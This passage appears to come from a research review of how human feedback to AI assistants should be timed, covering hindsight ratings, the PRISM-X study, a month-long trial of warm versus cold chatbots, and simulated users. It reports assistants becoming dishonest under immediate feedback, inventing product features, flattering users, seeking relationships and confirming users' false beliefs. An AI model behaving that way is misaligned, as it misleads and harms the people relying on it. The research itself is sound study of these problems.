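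Immediate feedback is reasonably informative about an honest assistant. People's first ratings of the hindsight chatbot were significantly related to how well those people had actually done, but first ratings of the other chatbot were not. Training on immediate feedback can make an assistant less honest, and the ratings then stop being informative when developers most need them.

Training also affected results outside shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, the original Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate feedback 0.43, and the hindsight version 0.50.

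These differences are large, but the experiment was artificial. Nobody bought a television, the researchers set the requirements, and the typical session lasted just under five minutes. The "outcome" was a message about whether the product had the required feature. The second rating still answered a conceptual query, because people had to imagine owning a television with the wrong resolution. The study therefore shows how much it matters to give people the facts before they rate advice, but not what they would have learned from watching that television for a month.

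The training data came from simulated customers, and both chatbots were small even by the standards of the time. A larger model might invent fewer features, so there would be less to correct with feedback given after the outcome.

### Does a longer conversation change people's minds?

People who can't wait for an outcome can still use an assistant for longer before judging it. *PRISM-X*, which brought back 530 of PRISM's participants, compared a judgment after one reply with judgments after a conversation. Each person used four versions of Llama: the original, one trained on the combined preferences of all PRISM participants, one trained to adapt to each participant, and one given a description of the person in its instructions.

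People wrote an opening message, read replies from four models and picked their favorite. They then talked with all four side by side for at least two minutes, ranked and rated them, and said what they would pay for each. They repeated this for four topics, and the whole session took 52 minutes on average.

The extra minutes of conversation didn't change the overall order of the models, so the first reply was enough to identify the one people liked best. After that reply, people chose the individually trained model 31.8% of the time, the group-trained one 28.5%, the original 22.0% and the one with a description 17.7%. The individually trained model's odds of being the favorite were 1.5 times the original's after the first reply and 1.7 times after the conversations. For the group-trained model, the odds were 1.3 times the original's after the first reply and 1.6 times after the conversations.

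Individual answers were much less consistent. On average, the study's measures agreed on a person's favorite 65% of the time. Agreement was lowest, at about 30% to 39%, between what people said they preferred and what they did, such as which model they wrote to first or how much they typed to it. Two random picks from four models would agree 25% of the time.

Some of this disagreement is inconsistency. The researchers turned each person's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person had just given for the same conversations. The two rankings had the same favorite only 68.8% of the time, so first choices could hardly match later rankings much more often than that, even if people learned nothing from the conversations.

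### What short trials reward

*PRISM-X* also examined what the preferred models did differently. Another language model scored every conversation from 1 to 10 for several traits. The two models trained on people's preferences scored higher than the other two by 0.50 points for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), 0.63 points for relationship-seeking (acting like a friend instead of a tool), and 0.46 points for giving specific answers.

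All three traits went with higher ratings. After adjusting for length, each extra point of specificity went with 4.9 more points out of 100, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by the differences between the models gives a rough estimate that sycophancy and relationship-seeking together account for about 1.8 points of the trained models' lead of roughly seven, and specificity for about 2.2. These are correlations, so they may exaggerate or understate the real effects, but sycophancy doesn't seem to be the main reason people liked the trained models.

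Length mattered more when people chose after only one reply. Each additional 100 characters in that reply was associated with 57% higher odds of being chosen. Once the researchers controlled for length, the group-trained model's advantage after one reply almost disappeared.

The paper warns that such preferences reinforce themselves, because people reward a little flattery, training adds more of it, and the next round of ratings comes from conversations with a more flattering model. Something similar happened within conversations: when the model was more flattering in one turn, the person tended to be more flattering in the next, and vice versa. A 52-minute session can't show whether any of this harms people.

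### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people for long enough to distinguish liking an assistant from benefiting from it. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of Llama that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They made these versions by adjusting the model's internal activity by different amounts, which gave finer control than written instructions. Participants talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Most spent between two and three hours in total, not much more than in Hui and Boutilier's experiential sessions, but spread over a month.

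The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. Scores are out of 100 except in the last row.

| Measure | Difference (warm minus cold) | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 11 points in the first session | Fell to 4 points |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | No clear change |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points on average | Grew |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 6 points at the end | Measured only before and after |
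| Emotional health | None at the end | Measured only before and after |

People's first impressions exaggerated the difference between the warm and cold versions but correctly showed which they found more engaging. They got used to the warm versions and slowly came to like the cold ones more than they had at first, yet they still found the warm ones more engaging after 20 sessions. If the gap had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have closed after about six weeks, but the study ended too early to show whether it did.

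Meanwhile, people became more attached. Over the month, they felt sadder when a conversation ended, even as they felt less understood by the chatbot. About 23% of participants came to like their chatbot less but want it more. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would respond this way.

The researchers detected no difference in emotional health at the end between people who used warm and cold versions of the chatbot, and the estimate was precise enough to make a difference of more than about 0.05 standard deviations unlikely. Since everyone used some version, the comparison doesn't show whether using a chatbot is better than not using one.

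These results complicate the case for asking later, because choosing the right question mattered more than waiting. A developer who asked "How sad would you be to lose it?" after a month would have got an answer that favored the warm versions even more strongly than at the start. Asking "How helpful was it?" would have shown on the first day that warmth made no difference. Asking the right question early doesn't always work, though, because people who talked about emotional subjects rated their chatbot's helpfulness lower and lower over the month, compared with people who talked about politics.

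Some benefits do take weeks to appear. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week randomized trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app that people used about three and a half days a week. Users reported more positive feelings than the control group, by 0.23 standard deviations at week 4 and 0.33 at week 6, when the average user felt better than about 63% of the control group. This doesn't conflict with Kirk and colleagues' result, because Flourish was built to improve wellbeing, whereas they varied only the manner of a general-purpose chatbot.

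### When people never find out

Feedback after the outcome also assumes that people recognize a bad outcome. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for harm in real conversations with AI assistants. Some users had sent assistant-written messages to a partner or someone close to them and later regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". A rating from these users a week later would have been very informative.

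Other users had acted on false beliefs that an assistant had confirmed. They had filed documents, ended relationships, moved house or confronted people they thought were conspiring against them. Most still held the belief and expressed no regret. If asked for feedback, they would probably have praised the assistant, and training on that praise would have made the problem worse.

The study could detect regret only when people returned to the same conversation and mentioned it, so it can't show how common either reaction is. But it identifies a kind of mistake that waiting won't correct. Simulating the outcome might work better, because the simulation doesn't have to assume that the user's belief is true.

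### Waiting for outcomes or simulating them

Simulating feedback is far quicker than collecting it from people. Liang and colleagues needed a little over two days of computing to generate their training comparisons for a task, and another one or two days to train a chatbot on them. Collecting 11,000 judgments from people, at five minutes each, would take about 900 hours of their time, not counting any wait for outcomes.

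How far a simulation can be trusted depends on what it has to predict. A program can look up whether a television has 8K. Liang and colleagues also compared their simulated customer with real people in ten shopping scenarios, and in all ten it preferred the same shop as most of the 30 participants. *PRISM-X* set a harder test, in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, played each participant using that person's own profile. It reproduced the overall order of the four models fairly well. But it picked the person's favorite only 40.1% of the time when it ranked transcripts of their real conversations, and 32.3% of the time when it held the conversations itself, both far below the 68.8% for people's own ratings.

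When the simulated participants flattered the model, it became less flattering in the next turn, the opposite of what happened with real people. A developer who used them to test whether flattery builds up over a conversation would get the wrong answer. Newer simulators may be better, but someone has to check them against real people before developers rely on them.

Asking for feedback later takes little of people's time, since a follow-up question can be as short as the first one. But the feedback arrives later, and some people never answer. In Kirk and colleagues' second study, participants had one conversation and were asked to complete a final survey a month later, and 13% didn't finish. Unpaid users would probably drop out much more often, and those with the worst experience may be the first to leave.

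It is also hard to know how long to wait. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings approach a perfectly informed judgment as the period they cover gets longer. But if consequences count 1% less for each day they lie in the future, a rating after 30 days could, in the worst case, still miss 73% of the possible difference between two pieces of advice, and it would take about a year to bring that below 3%. Most advice has its effects sooner than this, as when a bad restaurant recommendation spoils a single evening.

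A few later ratings can measure people's eventual opinion more accurately than any number of first ratings. In the shopping study, first ratings overstated people's later opinion of the immediate-feedback chatbot by 1.09 points, and collecting more of them would not have reduced that error. Later ratings varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 1.55, but the average of three has a smaller typical error of 1.55/√3, or about 0.9. For the hindsight chatbot, first and later ratings differed by only 0.02, so waiting for later ratings would not have helped.

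A developer can't know in advance which of these situations applies, but can find out with little effort by asking everyone right away and then asking a random sample again after a week or a month. If the two sets of answers agree, the early ones are good enough. Otherwise, the developer can use the later answers to estimate how much to correct the early ones, as researchers did when they used ratings from a small group that handled real messenger bags to correct those from a large online group.

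Users probably also find it more acceptable for an assistant to ask how things went than to infer it from their behavior. In *PRISM-X*, people rated the acceptability of learning from instructions and ratings at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 53 for methods that infer what people want from sources such as their chat history, personality or facial expressions.
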